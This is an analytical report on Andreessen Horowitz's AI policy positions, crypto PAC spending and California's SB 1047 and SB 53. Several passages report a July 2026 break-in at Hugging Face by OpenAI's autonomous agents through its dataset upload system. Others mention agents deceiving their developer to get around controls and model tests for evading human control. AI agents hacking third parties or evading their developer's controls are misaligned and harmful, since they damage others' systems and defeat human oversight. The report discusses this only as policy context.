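Fairshake told the newsletter Crypto In America that it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divided the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Those figures total 84 wins in 92 races, close to Fairshake's own count. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

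Most of those losses came from a few races. Husted and two losing House Republicans, Bill Huizenga in Michigan and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin, accounted for $58.6 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary and, with Protect Progress, millions more on her main rivals. Stratton won the primary and then the seat. Fairshake's only win in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Osborn, who lost to the incumbent, Senator Pete Ricketts.

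White's division is more informative than the overall win rate, though it may be slightly unfair to Fairshake. A candidate can become the favorite partly because Fairshake's reserve deters challengers, and any group that puts its largest sums into difficult races will lose some of them. The total also depends heavily on Ohio, without which only about a fifth of the remaining $98 million went to losing campaigns. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent backed winners.

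Gallego objected that Fairshake had spent against Brown in Ohio but not against Susan Collins, a Republican senator who voted against the Clarity Act. He concluded that Fairshake wanted to keep Republicans in power. Brown's record on crypto gave Fairshake a reason to oppose him whatever his party, but if it judged candidates only by their crypto votes, it would have had a reason to oppose Collins too.

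The published totals for 2026 differ mainly because they cover different groups. White's $154.5 million is the independent spending of Fairshake and its two affiliates, while her $170 million covers all crypto super PACs. A third figure, $166 million, is consistent with Politico's count for Fairshake alone, in which about $55 million in Ohio is roughly a third of the network's spending. The $11 million or so above White's $154.5 million may be costs such as staff and consultants, which do not count as independent expenditures.

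The losses give Democrats control over crypto legislation. Brown could chair the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, and people who spoke to The Block thought he was unlikely to introduce crypto bills there. House Democrats are discussing their own bill, which would give the SEC a larger role. But Gottheimer, whom Fairshake supported in 2024, said in December that he could easily see the parties agreeing on a new Clarity Act in 2027, with ethics rules and more protection for investors.

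## What the firm wants AI law to say

In crypto, Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress for laws that would make its companies' products clearly legal. In AI, it mainly asks legislators not to regulate model development. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025) says the rules should instead cover harmful use, a principle the firm states as "regulate use, not development". Matt Perault is the firm's head of AI policy, and Collin McCune runs its government affairs.

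### The case for regulating use

The firm advised the White House on a national AI plan in March 2025. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) compared AI models with computers, which are also general tools. They wrote that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids people to hurt others with one. They wanted legislators to treat AI models the same way.

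Andreessen Horowitz argued that existing law already covers most harmful uses of AI, because the laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust make no exception for it. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat customers, for example, still commits fraud. The firm wants legislators to see that those laws are enforced and to fill any gaps they find. It argued that rules on AI development do not protect consumers directly, and that their cost falls hardest on small companies, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

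a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from January 2026, added a practical argument. One speaker on the a16z recording said that a law on development has to describe the systems it covers, and every definition of AI so far has gone out of date and left loopholes. A law against fraud avoids this problem because it need not mention AI at all.

The comparison with computers doesn't settle whether the law should treat AI models like computers, which it mostly doesn't regulate, or like cars. American law regulates how companies make many products that people can use well or badly. Car makers must meet safety standards, and drivers are also responsible for how they drive. Even computers have to meet federal limits on radio interference.

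*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) defends relying on existing law more fully. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes a pattern that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. He thinks legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to write good rules for it, and he expects regulatory capture of whatever they write. He argues that general law on injuries, contracts and crime can adapt case by case. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general". One of his examples of the pattern is the elevator, though states still inspect elevators and few passengers would want the inspections to end.

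### Marginal risk

The firm's test for new rules is "marginal risk". Casado (2024), one of the firm's general partners, defined it in the opinion article *a16z partner Martin Casado* as a new class of risk, introduced by a technology, that requires a basic shift in policy. His example was the internet, which brought worms (programs that spread on their own between computers) and made the countries most reliant on computers the most vulnerable. He argued that governments should keep their current rules until research establishes what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems.

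Casado said many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". He also cited cars that drive more safely than humans as evidence that AI is safe. That example doesn't help his case much, because California requires companies to get a state permit before testing driverless cars on public roads.

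In the debate over open models, the term has a narrower meaning. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked whether openness adds danger beyond what closed models already present. It concluded that the government should monitor open models but not restrict them. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) recount this conclusion with approval in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*.

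The choice of baseline can decide how risky an open model looks. In a made-up example, an amateur has a 1 percent chance of completing some dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 3 percent with a closed model and 4 percent with an open one. The open model adds only one percentage point of risk over the closed model, which may look tolerable, but it quadruples the risk compared with the search engine.

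Much of the evidence on the newest AI models comes from tests inside the companies that build them. Asking for evidence before regulating seems reasonable, but a government that doesn't require anyone to produce it could wait a long time.

### The case for open models

Ramaswamy and Perault make three main arguments for open models, on competition, security and China. On competition, they argue that startups and researchers can build on an open model cheaply, without depending on a large lab. They cite economic research estimating that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 percent and saved consumers $25 billion.

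The security argument comes from ordinary open-source software, where outsiders can read the code and find its flaws. It applies only partly to open AI models. Researchers can run and probe these models freely, which is useful, but they cannot read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code.

Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 percent of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones. They also cite a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, in which Chinese open models reached 30 percent of usage in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical. But if the figures are even roughly right, restrictions on American open models would push many developers toward Chinese models, and American legislatures would have little power to regulate the makers of those models.

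The paper warns against rules that would in effect ban open models. For instance, a law might require developers to revoke the license of a customer who misuses a model. Open-source licenses cannot be revoked, so open developers could not comply. The paper also argues that disclosure duties should fall on whoever did the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because a startup that adapts somebody else's model may not know what went into it. Both points are fair, and a legislature could address them with careful drafting.

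### The nine-part proposal

The firm set out its program most fully in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, the week after President Trump signed an order pressing states to drop their AI laws. The roadmap's nine parts cover harmful uses, children, catastrophic risks, transparency, the roles of Congress and the states, workers and students, infrastructure, research, and government services. Only the parts on children and transparency would put specific new duties on AI companies.

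**Harmful uses.** Congress would state that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law applies when AI is involved. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps and get the money and staff to bring cases. A company that sells hiring software would face much the same law as before. In negligence cases, judges would consider whether a defendant had taken good-faith precautions, judged by best practice for its industry and size. A ten-person startup might then avoid liability for an omission that would make a large company liable, and the person it harmed might not be compensated.

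The roadmap does not settle who is responsible when one company trains a model, another runs it and a third sells a product built on it. In April 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault said it would usually be the company selling the product, and that open-source developers should not be liable for downstream misuse at all. That exemption would change existing law, because ordinary negligence law can hold a company responsible when it carelessly makes someone else's foreseeable wrongdoing easier.

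**Children.** This is the most demanding part. Children under 13 could not use AI services without a parent's consent. For users aged 13 to 17, providers would have to:

- let parents adjust privacy and content settings, limit hours of use and see basic information about how their child uses the service
- tell the child that the system is an AI, not a human or a licensed professional, and that it is not meant for emergencies

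Providers would also need protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. The chatbot would have to refuse to describe suicide methods and refer the user to help. A company would have to train or filter its chatbot to comply, so the firm does accept some rules on how companies build their products.

The extra protections for teenagers apply only when a provider knows that a user is a minor, and the firm doesn't propose requiring providers to find out. A provider that never asks for proof of age might not have to give a 15-year-old any extra protection. Critics have reason to scrutinize this because the firm invests in such products. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey for the watchdog group The Midas Project, says the firm's portfolio includes companion apps linked to suicide and to disturbing behavior toward children. Johnston chose 18 of the firm's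 "most notorious" investments, so his list is weak evidence about the rest of the portfolio, but those are the companies such a rule would need to cover.

**Catastrophic risks.** The firm suggests, as "one option", a federal technical office that would test what models can do in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control. It also wants antitrust exceptions so AI companies can warn each other about criminals misusing their models, and looser rules for banks that want to use AI against cyberattacks.

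A developer would not have to test its own model, submit it to the office, delay its release after a bad result or report an accident. The firm argues that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. But in the same passage it predicts that AI will let people with minimal skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Even with the same tools, defenders may be worse off if a small hospital, for example, faces attackers who could not have threatened it before. The argument also doesn't extend to biological weapons, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen does not supply everyone else with a vaccine.

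**Transparency.** Developers of base models (the general models on which others build) would publish a short list of "AI model facts":

1. who built the model
2. when it was released and what period its training data covers
3. its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports
4. the languages it supports
5. its terms of service or license

Less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. The firm compares the list to a nutrition label, but the list contains no test results, known dangers or safety measures. The firm itself warns that "transparency for transparency's sake adds costs without adding value", and its own list comes close to that, since developers already publish most of these facts because customers need them. California's 2025 law requires considerably more, including a published safety plan.

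**Congress and the states.** Congress would regulate how developers build models, and states would regulate harmful uses within their borders. States could still enforce their own laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and their courts could still hear injury claims. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* noted that this broke with exclusive national oversight. In *Who Regulates AI?*, a16z argues that if states could regulate development, one large state could set the rules for the whole country.

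The line between use and development is hard to draw. A state law against discrimination in hiring regulates use, and one requiring a safety plan before training regulates development. But a law requiring chatbots to refuse questions about suicide methods could be either, since it protects residents from a specific harm by dictating how a model behaves. The firm doesn't say who would decide how to classify such a law.

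The remaining four parts would have the government spend or buy. They include training for workers, funding for research, and a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers access to computing power and data. The government would also make its purchasing accessible to Little Tech, and energy policy would keep startups from paying for the power needs of the biggest data center operators. Some of these measures would reduce large companies' advantage more directly than any exemption from a safety law.

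If a laboratory's own tests showed that its new model gives useful help in making a pathogen, under the roadmap the laboratory could publish the five facts, leave out the test result and release the model. The federal office might discover the problem, if Congress had created the office and it had access to the model. If somebody then used the model in an attack, prosecutors could charge that person.

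### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In his December 2023 post, Horowitz said what AI law should leave alone but said little about what it should contain. He and Andreessen named no AI bill in their July 2024 essay.

The firm became more specific in 2025. In February, *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) proposed that Congress take charge of the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, along with liability for their content and for intellectual property. It also raised the possibility of a temporary moratorium on state regulation while researchers gathered data. The March advice to the White House kept the division between Congress and the states and added a request to clarify that copyright law lets developers train models on protected work. The firm's summary of that advice lacks three things found in the December roadmap: rules for children, federal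 testing for dangerous capabilities and a disclosure duty.

The firm thus went from rejecting rules to accepting a few, probably for political reasons. The Daily Upside reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter against curtailing state AI laws, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, meant to go ahead with his own AI rules. A federal law that displaced state rules needed votes from people who shared those concerns, and protections for children were an obvious thing to offer them. The firm has not changed its central demand, since nothing in the roadmap would stop or delay the release of a model.

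A security breach tested that position in the summer of 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its internal network through its dataset upload system (Coleman 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy Update*). Hugging Face later learned that the attack had come from OpenAI's agents, according to the Tech Policy Press discussion *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*.

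The firm's podcast kept to the earlier position later that month. On July 26, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed the growing push to restrict open models, which Horowitz opposes. The next day's episode, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), was subtitled "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet". In it, Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, argued that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they did not yet understand. The firm's descriptions of the two episodes do not mention the break-in.

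In August the firm also faced criticism over the Trump administration's largely secret approach to the cyber risks of advanced models. Some people argued that the secrecy favored larger companies, and Techdirt asked how the firm could reconcile its support for Trump with a process that was worse for Little Tech than Biden's had been. The question is reasonable, because a startup can't comply with or object to rules it isn't allowed to see.

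### Evidence on compliance costs

The firm argues that state laws burden startups because any legal duty takes a larger share of a small company's resources than a large one's, and because a patchwork of state laws multiplies the cost of compliance.

Simple arithmetic supports the first part. If a report takes one employee three months, it uses 3.6 percent of a year's work at a company of seven people and 0.0036 percent at a company of 7,000. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the firm who sits on startup boards, describes companies of about seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with any knowledge of law. He says writing an impact report would slow them down substantially. His account is plausible, but he has a stake in the outcome and gives no figures for cost or delay.

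The Constitution sometimes requires courts to weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The firm concedes that the data for this are scarce. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges "almost never have the data to do this well" and accept that the shortage could lead courts to strike down good laws as well as uphold bad ones. They propose that states estimate a law's costs and benefits before passing it and review the results every six to twelve months, and that companies report their compliance costs anonymously.

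These proposals are sensible, although anonymous reports from companies that dislike a law would need careful checking. But Ramaswamy and Perault offer no cost figures, even though their firm has stakes in hundreds of startups and is unusually well placed to collect some. They count bills instead. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and over 1,500 by March 2026, but a company has to comply only with the bills that become law and apply to it.

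Cost estimates from privacy law would not fill the gap either, because a privacy law can reach any business that keeps customer records, while a frontier safety law applies to a handful of developers.

The main objection is that legislators already exempt small companies, but the firm replies that the exemptions work badly. Appenzeller calls any threshold based on computing power a "time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. He says a leading AI chip can perform about four quadrillion operations a second, a thousand times more than ten years earlier. One such chip would need almost 800 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, while a chip a thousand times faster would need under ten months. So the threshold does go out of date, but this takes a decade or so, and a legislature can revise it. The firm's own roadmap would exempt "less powerful" models, which also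 requires some measure of power.

Appenzeller has a stronger argument about training costs. A startup that adapts an open model may not know what the original developer spent, and a law may not specify whether that money counts. He and Perault prefer a threshold based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers. But they complain that California's revenue threshold would put a young company with $500 million in annual sales and few employees in the same category as Google, even though such a company could surely afford lawyers too.

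The dispute is partly about which startups the firm has in mind. Perault says startups should be able to compete at the frontier, and Appenzeller mentions teams of a few PhD students who raise more than $100 million. A safety law might well apply to such a team. But the firm's argument about cost depends mostly on startups that cannot pay for legal advice, which have little in common with these teams.

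Critics of deregulation also have limited evidence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that investment flows toward regulated markets. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental regulation. Like research on privacy laws, it is a poor guide to what a safety plan would cost an AI startup.

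### Harms that punishment cannot undo

The most serious objection to the principle is that punishment would come too late for some harms. Punishing harmful use assumes that investigators can find the culprit and that a court can put the damage right, and neither may be true of an engineered pathogen. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, warns that frontier models will be able to guide groups with modest resources through making one, which only a few state laboratories could once do. He also fears that companies racing each other will release systems that nobody can control.

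Tracing the user may also be impossible, because someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. Before release, only the developer can examine and change the model, unless it gives others access. A law that places no duty on the developer at that stage gives up the only chance to prevent the harm rather than punish it afterward.

The firm can answer that rules for American developers would not stop a determined attacker. Powerful open models are already available from China, and, as Appenzeller says, "Bad guys don't tend to follow rules." Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that a country gains little lasting advantage by giving up safety for speed. But the narrowing gap also gives the firm's argument some support, because American rules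 alone would probably keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for only a few months, unless China adopted similar ones. Those months could still be valuable if governments used them to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The firm's other answer, the federal testing office, is the better one because some dangers need investigating before anyone misuses a model. But it departs from the principle, since testing models for dangerous capabilities means examining what developers have built rather than what users have done. To catch a dangerous model in time, the office would also need a right to see it before release and some power to act on what it found, and the roadmap provides neither.

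The Hugging Face attack poses a different problem for the principle, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. The main federal law against hacking generally punishes intentional break-ins, so it is hard to apply if nobody at OpenAI intended this one. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, the kind of general law that Dickinson trusts. A rule on how laboratories must contain their agents during testing would address the cause more directly, but it would regulate development.

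Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help fend off the attack, according to the discussion in Tech Policy Press. The episode also helped the firm's case, because it supports the claim that defenders need open models and the firm's complaint that the leading ones are Chinese.

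## California's AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

Andreessen Horowitz's first major fight over AI law was in California. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, that imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a campaign in which the firm was one of the most vocal opponents. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill also written by Wiener.

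Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would crush startups and open-source developers. The bill's wording mostly contradicts the claim about startups, but the claim about open-source developers has more merit.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar amounts.

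The purpose was to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight, through acts that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

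Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with a testing procedure. It had to publish the plan, though it could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety. Before release it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. After release it had to submit yearly audits, yearly compliance statements and prompt reports of safety incidents to the state.

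Legislators softened the bill in August 2024. The table compares the final text with the wording that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted or described in an August 2 letter to Wiener.

| | Early August 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks | Had to meet a duty of "reasonable care" |
| Shutdown | Covered models, and modified copies under the developer's control | Only models and copies under the developer's control |
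| Audit | Outside auditor, with no protection for confidential material, according to the firm | Yearly outside audit from 2026, exempt from public records requests |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost | 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Liability | Fines of 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeat violations, and orders to shut down or delete a model | Fines up to the same percentages for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, plus damages and court orders |

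### The firm's campaign

The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024), before the firm began to campaign in public. On June 19 the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which one of its partners, Midha (2024), asked listeners to call their Assembly members before the August vote and to post their objections on Twitter. He said the bill had blindsided startups and their investors. The firm also published an open letter and set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send. On the site, the firm claimed that the bill would let China take the lead in AI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

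Wiener answered on July 1 in an open letter to the firm and to Y Combinator, a startup incubator that was also fighting the bill. In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he noted that he had published an outline in September 2023 to get early comments. He asked both organizations for detailed proposals, which he said neither had sent. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied in the letter of August 2, disputing Wiener's points one by one but offering no alternative wording.

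The August amendments met several of the objections in that letter. The firm may have influenced the amendments, but others also wanted changes. Google, for example, had said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

The firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and privately encouraged senior politicians to speak against the bill, according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, a fierce attack on the firm's campaign. The article does not name the adviser or state the fee.

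Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in a Fortune opinion article that the bill's shutdown rule would devastate open-source developers. She did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her new AI company, which was worth $1 billion, Lovely reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, then cited Li in opposing the bill. Li may well have held the same view without the investment, but readers should have known about it.

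Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and argued that large companies with many lawyers would shape its definitions to suit themselves. Transformer found no Big Tech company that publicly supported the bill. IBM opposed it, Meta had concerns, and every major AI company was either lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was. OpenAI, in which the firm holds a stake, later sent a letter of opposition. This opposition makes deliberate capture unlikely, but it doesn't fully disprove Midha's claim, because a company can dislike a law that would hurt its smaller rivals even more.

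### The claim about startups

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training. It cited the many AI startups, including several it had invested in, that had raised more than $100 million. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a company that raises $100 million doesn't usually spend all of it on one model. Midha had asked whether researchers' salaries, data and human feedback would count toward the cost, and under the final text they would not.

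The firm also claimed, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The final text did cover modified copies, but it placed the safety duties on developers, and a company became a developer only by training or fine-tuning above the thresholds.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law would quickly cover more models, writing that at least three already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning, but the firm was counting the operations used in the models' original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached 10^26.

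The firm then compared the thresholds with American export limits from the 1990s, which today's smartphones would exceed. Those limits were based on a computer's speed, whereas SB 1047 used the total number of operations. At the firm's figure of 15.8 trillion operations a second, an iPhone 14 would take about 200,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Cheaper chips would not have brought small companies under the law either, because the $100 million threshold would have remained.

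Wiener exaggerated in the other direction when he wrote that the bill did not apply to startups. SB 1047 did not exempt young companies or companies without revenue, so a startup that spent $150 million on a single training run would have had the same obligations as Google. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in several AI labs that want to compete at that level, so its objection had some basis in their case.

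### The claim about open models

The firm's allies often warned that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the rule had never applied to models outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Lovely treats the warning as a plain falsehood, which seems a little harsh, since the definition in the version the firm was reading mentioned the developer's control only for modified copies. The final text made clear that the rule covered only models within the developer's control.

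The duties before release were a more serious problem for open developers. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the modified copies covered by the bill would cause a critical harm. It also had to test what could happen if users removed the safeguards. A company cannot block misuse of a model it has published, so an open model might have been too risky to release even though a closed version was acceptable. That result is sensible if the model can help somebody make a pathogen, because the open version is more dangerous.

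Midha compared the bill to holding car makers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. The comparison leaves out that developers owed only reasonable care under the bill, and only against critical harms to which their models materially contributed.

SB 1047 could still have hurt startups indirectly. Many build on open models from larger companies, and they would lose those models if the larger companies stopped publishing. This is Andreessen Horowitz's best argument that the bill would have hurt Little Tech, since exempting small companies would not have solved the problem. The firm pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release a model in the European Union because of regulations there. Leaving its home state would have been a much bigger step, and the firm did not show that Meta was considering it.

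### Liability and moving out of state

Midha said developers would have to prove that nobody could use their models for the hazards listed in the bill. Lovely called this untrue, and the firm's own letter supports him. In it, the firm quoted the bill's statement that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" and complained instead that the standard was vague.

The best-known claim about prison came from Y Combinator, which organized a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, so their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, making the statements less useful. That could well have happened, and removing the perjury clause reduced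 the problem.

Wiener argued that people harmed by AI could already sue its developers. The firm answered that contracts with users often prevent negligence claims over purely economic losses. But the victims of a biological attack would suffer physical injury, and most would have no contract with the developer. Wiener understated the bill's reach when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. The final text allowed a fine when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, and a court order for any violation.

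The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could escape the law by leaving California. Wiener said it would apply to any developer doing business in the state. The firm noted that the bill contained no such test, and the final definition of a developer did not include one. The firm expected courts to limit the law to conduct inside California, which would give developers a reason to leave. It also argued that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. Because of the veto, no court had to decide either question.

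### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine since May, but the campaign against the bill fell far short of stopping it in the legislature, and the decision passed to Newsom.

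Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

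Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles the firm's position, especially his objection to computing thresholds and his interest in how people use a system. But his point about small models could justify regulating more companies, including startups. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. The firm had told Wiener that the bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil".

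In December, Fortune (2024) called the firm's effort a "winning crusade" and named its partner Martin Casado as a particularly forceful opponent. Casado conceded that, as a venture capitalist, he was clearly biased. The bill's supporters also featured the firm prominently in their account of the defeat, and Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* described its campaign as unusually public and confrontational.

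This evidence does not establish that the firm caused the veto. Newsom's message does not mention the firm, and many others were also pressing him. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of investment firms, asked him to veto the bill in *Request for Veto* (NVCA 2024). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener about the bill (House Science Committee Democrats 2024), and he disputed several of her claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener 2024). A lobbyist close to Newsom would have given the firm a way to reach the one person who could still stop the bill, but no public record shows what the lobbyist told him. It seems likely that the firm helped make the bill controversial enough to veto, but impossible to tell whether Newsom would have signed it otherwise.

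### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with a bill that relied mostly on disclosure. The Senate gave the bill final approval 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

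The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the one for training cost. Any company that trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer with a few basic duties. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must do much more. Affiliates are companies under common control, so an ordinary minority investment by a venture capital firm would not push a startup over the $500 million limit.

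Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage risks from using models internally. They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

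The law defines reportable incidents narrowly, and most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered an agent acting on its own, without a user's request, if its behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which the prosecutor would have had to show.

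### What two companies would owe

Under SB 1047, a startup that spent $5 million on computing power to fine-tune an open model large enough to fall under both bills would have had no obligations, because it spent less than $10 million. The company that trained the original model could not have passed its own liability on to the startup by contract, because the bill made such terms void.

SB 53 counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward a model's total computing power, so the startup's version could be a frontier model. But the startup becomes a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computing power itself. At four quadrillion operations a second, Appenzeller's figure for a leading chip, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take almost seven million chip-hours. To afford that, the startup would have to rent the chips for about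 72 cents an hour, or less in practice, because no training run keeps its chips at full speed. On the most natural reading of SB 53, the startup would have no duties under it either.

Both bills would cover a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million that spends $200 million on the computing power for a new model and uses 2 × 10^26 operations.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it |
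| Before release | Test for critical harms and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| A model with unreasonable risk | No release | No direct ban |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down training and the models it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None, but it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
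| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Largest fine | $20 million, then $60 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

The largest SB 53 fine would be less than 0.2 percent of this company's annual revenue. SB 1047 would have exposed it to a much larger fine and could have prevented it from releasing the model.

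The firm's complaint best fits a third kind of company, one that spends $150 million to train a large model but has only $20 million in revenue. SB 1047 would have treated this company like the frontier developer in the table. SB 53 requires it to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not face the law's civil fines, which apply only to large frontier developers.

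### The firm's response and its own disclosure list

The firm continued to oppose state laws during the debate over SB 53, but its objections were less specific. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* describes a blog post in which the firm criticized some state bills only vaguely. Appenzeller and Perault complained about the revenue threshold later.

The "AI model facts" in the firm's December 2025 roadmap are close to what SB 53 requires of every frontier developer. Both include the release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses. The firm would also require the developer's name, the terms of service, the kinds of input and the period that the training data covers. SB 53 instead requires the developer's website, any general restrictions on use and a way for people to contact the developer.

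SB 53 differs from the firm's list mainly in what large companies must disclose. It requires them to publish their safety frameworks and summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The firm's list includes none of these requirements. If it replaced SB 53, OpenAI would no longer have to disclose its test results. A startup below the revenue threshold would gain very little, so helping Little Tech can hardly be the main reason to prefer the firm's list.

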